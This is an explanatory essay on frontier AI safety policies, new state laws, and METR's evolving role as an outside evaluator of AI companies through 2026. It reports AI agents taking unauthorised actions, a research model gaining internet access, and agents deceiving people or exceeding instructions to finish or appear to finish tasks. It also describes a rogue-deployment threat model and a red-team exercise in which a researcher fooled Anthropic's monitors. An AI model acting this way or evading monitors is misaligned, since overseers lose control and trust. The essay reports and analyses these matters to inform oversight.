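The hope that other companies would write policies has largely come true. Sixteen companies promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, names several signatories that had published none, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR says inclusion in the index is not an endorsement.

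Legislators have begun to make some of this compulsory, as ARC Evals hoped. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it will require such developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

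These laws make it harder for a company to have no policy, but they let it set its own red lines. They also do not turn Anthropic's RSP into law. The company calls it voluntary and addresses SB 53's specific requirements in separate documents.

### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work in the late summer of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) attributes the pause to OpenAI's conclusion that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. "Critical" is the name of the highest capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to an RSP. If OpenAI meant the word in that sense, this pause came close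 to what Barnes had in mind, a company stopping because of what its models might be able to do.

According to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic had also paused some training and evaluations around the start of September, after its agents took unauthorised actions.

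An RSP built only around capability tests could miss faults in a developer's protections. If a model gets onto the internet without permission, the protections have a fault, whatever the model scores on a test. ARC Evals had included protections among the five components of an RSP, but it expected companies to check them mainly when a model's abilities approached a limit.

After the September pause, OpenAI began to require safety cases, and a review when a model moves from research to staff use and again when it moves to release. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of a fixed list of controls for each future level of capability. Both companies have moved towards the idea that Barnes, Christiano and Wijk started with in 2022, before they tried to write something more exact.

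## Can METR hold AI companies to account?

A company's safety policy is more convincing if an outsider checks that the company follows it. METR was not doing this in 2024, although many people believed it was. Barnes tried to correct them in a LessWrong post on 30 May, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, and again in her interview with Filan.

### What METR could not do in 2024

According to the post, METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal trials of what an audit might involve, or worked with the companies on research. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, as OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model. METR could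 not fine-tune GPT-4 and never tested the version OpenAI released, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems.

On AXRP, Barnes said that OpenAI approached her team as part of a wider programme in which outsiders tested GPT-4 for dangers, and that Anthropic also gave the team early access to Claude. The companies mostly wanted someone to run an evaluation for them. Her team was still working out what an evaluation should be, and agreed to do some "as a practice". She was puzzled that so many people had misunderstood, but said she felt bad if METR had given the impression that proper oversight already existed.

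As far as Barnes knew, no organisation could hold AI companies to account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to give the government the results of any safety tests they ran, but she was unsure whether it could make them run any. A company might also run a careless test, report the result and still meet every requirement.

Barnes set three conditions for real oversight. Outside evaluators must have guaranteed access, whether through the companies' own commitments, an industry standard or the law. The access must be good enough for a meaningful evaluation, and the evaluators must be free to disclose something about the results. Until those conditions are met, she said, "no one should consider us to be doing this kind of thing."

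### Designing tests, running them and checking compliance

Barnes compared AI evaluation to industries in which different people work out how to measure safety, carry out the crash tests and check that a manufacturer followed the procedures. METR mainly wanted to do the first job, by recommending evaluations and saying whether other people's evaluations were good evidence of safety. She thought at least one group outside the companies had to be able to do this.

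Barnes was open to several options for who should do the rest. A company might run the tests itself and have an outsider check them, or a government might run them. A commercial firm could also do it, with the government making sure it did not become sloppy. METR was willing to become an official auditor, but wrote in its post that this would depend on whether governments required access, whether companies cooperated and whether METR could hire enough people without neglecting its research.

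This division of labour explains why METR could be influential without authority. A company can adopt METR's tests, and a regulator can require them, without METR seeing the company's models. But someone still has to run the tests properly and report the results, and in 2024 nobody outside the companies had the power to ensure that.

### Barnes's agreement with OpenAI

Filan also asked about Barnes's own independence. When she left OpenAI in 2022, she signed a general release that included promises not to disparage the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed. She told Filan she had understood it to allow criticism that was obviously true and reasonable. She based this partly on asking the OpenAI employee handling her departure, which she admitted is "not how you're supposed to get legal advice". She also thought that suing someone over a fair criticism would look terrible for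 OpenAI.

Barnes said the non-disparagement promise had made little difference in practice, and that she had more or less forgotten it. Separate confidentiality agreements already covered what she had learned at OpenAI or through METR's work with it, so the promise mattered only for criticism based on public information. METR tries to avoid giving general opinions about companies anyway. She compared its role to measuring the air quality in a chicken barn rather than writing angry letters about the farm.

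She also once held equity in OpenAI. She had sold all of it by the end of 2023, after making a legally binding pledge to give 80% away through the charity Founders Pledge. Her team tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so she may still have held equity then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the company under evaluation as a condition of independence. Nothing suggests that the equity or the agreement changed what her team reported about GPT-4, but because of the secrecy clause, readers could not take the agreement into account.

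### Who pays for METR

METR is funded mainly by donations and, according to its website, has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments from the previous six months.

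Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. AI companies do give METR substantial free use of their models.

This funding protects METR if a company threatens to stop paying, but not if it threatens to stop cooperating, because METR cannot buy access to the company's unreleased models or internal data from anyone else.

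### Why testing before release comes too late

Companies and outside testers long focused on testing models before public release. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this treats AI too much like an ordinary product. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the car endangers people once they start using it. But a powerful AI model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, because someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself to outside machines. Barnes also argued against relying on pre-release tests in her 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

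Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a public model or tell its staff to stop using it, but the trained model still exists and someone can still steal it. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test it before many employees used it. It also asked for better security, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more openness about unreleased models. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary, since they can stop outsiders from misusing a model.

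To judge the danger from internal use, an outside evaluator has to know which models a company is running, what they are allowed to do and who is watching them. It learns little of this if it only receives a copy of the model a few weeks before launch.

### What four companies showed METR in early 2026

METR tried a broader assessment in 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models and to their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.

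METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to stop within months.

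The evidence on motive was mixed. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

To study opportunity, METR drew on an exercise in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic. As Wiblin (2026) describes it, the researcher had to imagine being an evil Claude and try to launch a rogue deployment without being caught. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. METR says they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. Models of the time did their hard thinking in writing, so METR thought it would be very difficult for them to evade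 monitoring in the same way. A company could not have learned this by testing the model alone.

This was a considerable advance by Barnes's 2024 standards. METR saw the models and much of the information about them, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. They could still remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions.

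Access was still far from guaranteed. Any company could leave before approving the use of its private information, without METR announcing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company began the exercise and withdrew. One reader of METR's summary commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR itself admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor important to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

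That dependence has not stopped METR from criticising a company in public. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR's bigger weakness is that it often has to take a company's word. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR said it had assumed good faith on many points, and that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

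### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, a month after promising stronger outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies.

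*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out five days later but was done under earlier, quite different terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication. It asked for no removals, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had only the company's restraint to rely on.

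METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. The approach allows METR to disclose whether a company has removed anything and whether any finding depends significantly on what is missing. METR used this right on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

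METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied private data on computing power, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment for the work.

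The estimate is uncertain, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because the index understated how good its earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

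Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

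### What critics want instead

Brinsa complains that the public received the verdict without the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts some secrecy as a condition of it. But he regrets the loss of the analysis of what might slow progress, which matters a great deal for predicting what comes next. He wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would compel disclosure, at least to legislators, who could read the evidence without handing it to Anthropic's competitors.

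Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, had raised a broader objection six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor needs clear claims to check and accepted methods for checking them, and neither exists yet for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also make it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly evaluator. By this standard the November assessment was only a partial success, because readers had to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they could not see. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

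Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that a credible evaluation requires more than access. Reviewers also need the right expertise, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Another group may need a copy of the model itself to repeat a test, and companies guard their models closely.

News reports can still make METR's role sound more official than it is. AP (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group" in its story on the November findings. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal powers and banks cannot refuse them, whereas METR worked inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

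An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). This comes closest to the guaranteed access Barnes asked for, because companies will not be able to decline the audit. Whether the law meets her other two conditions will depend on how much the auditors can see and publish. Cotra's objection applies here too, because a company with a weak safety policy could pass every year if auditors only check whether it has followed that policy.
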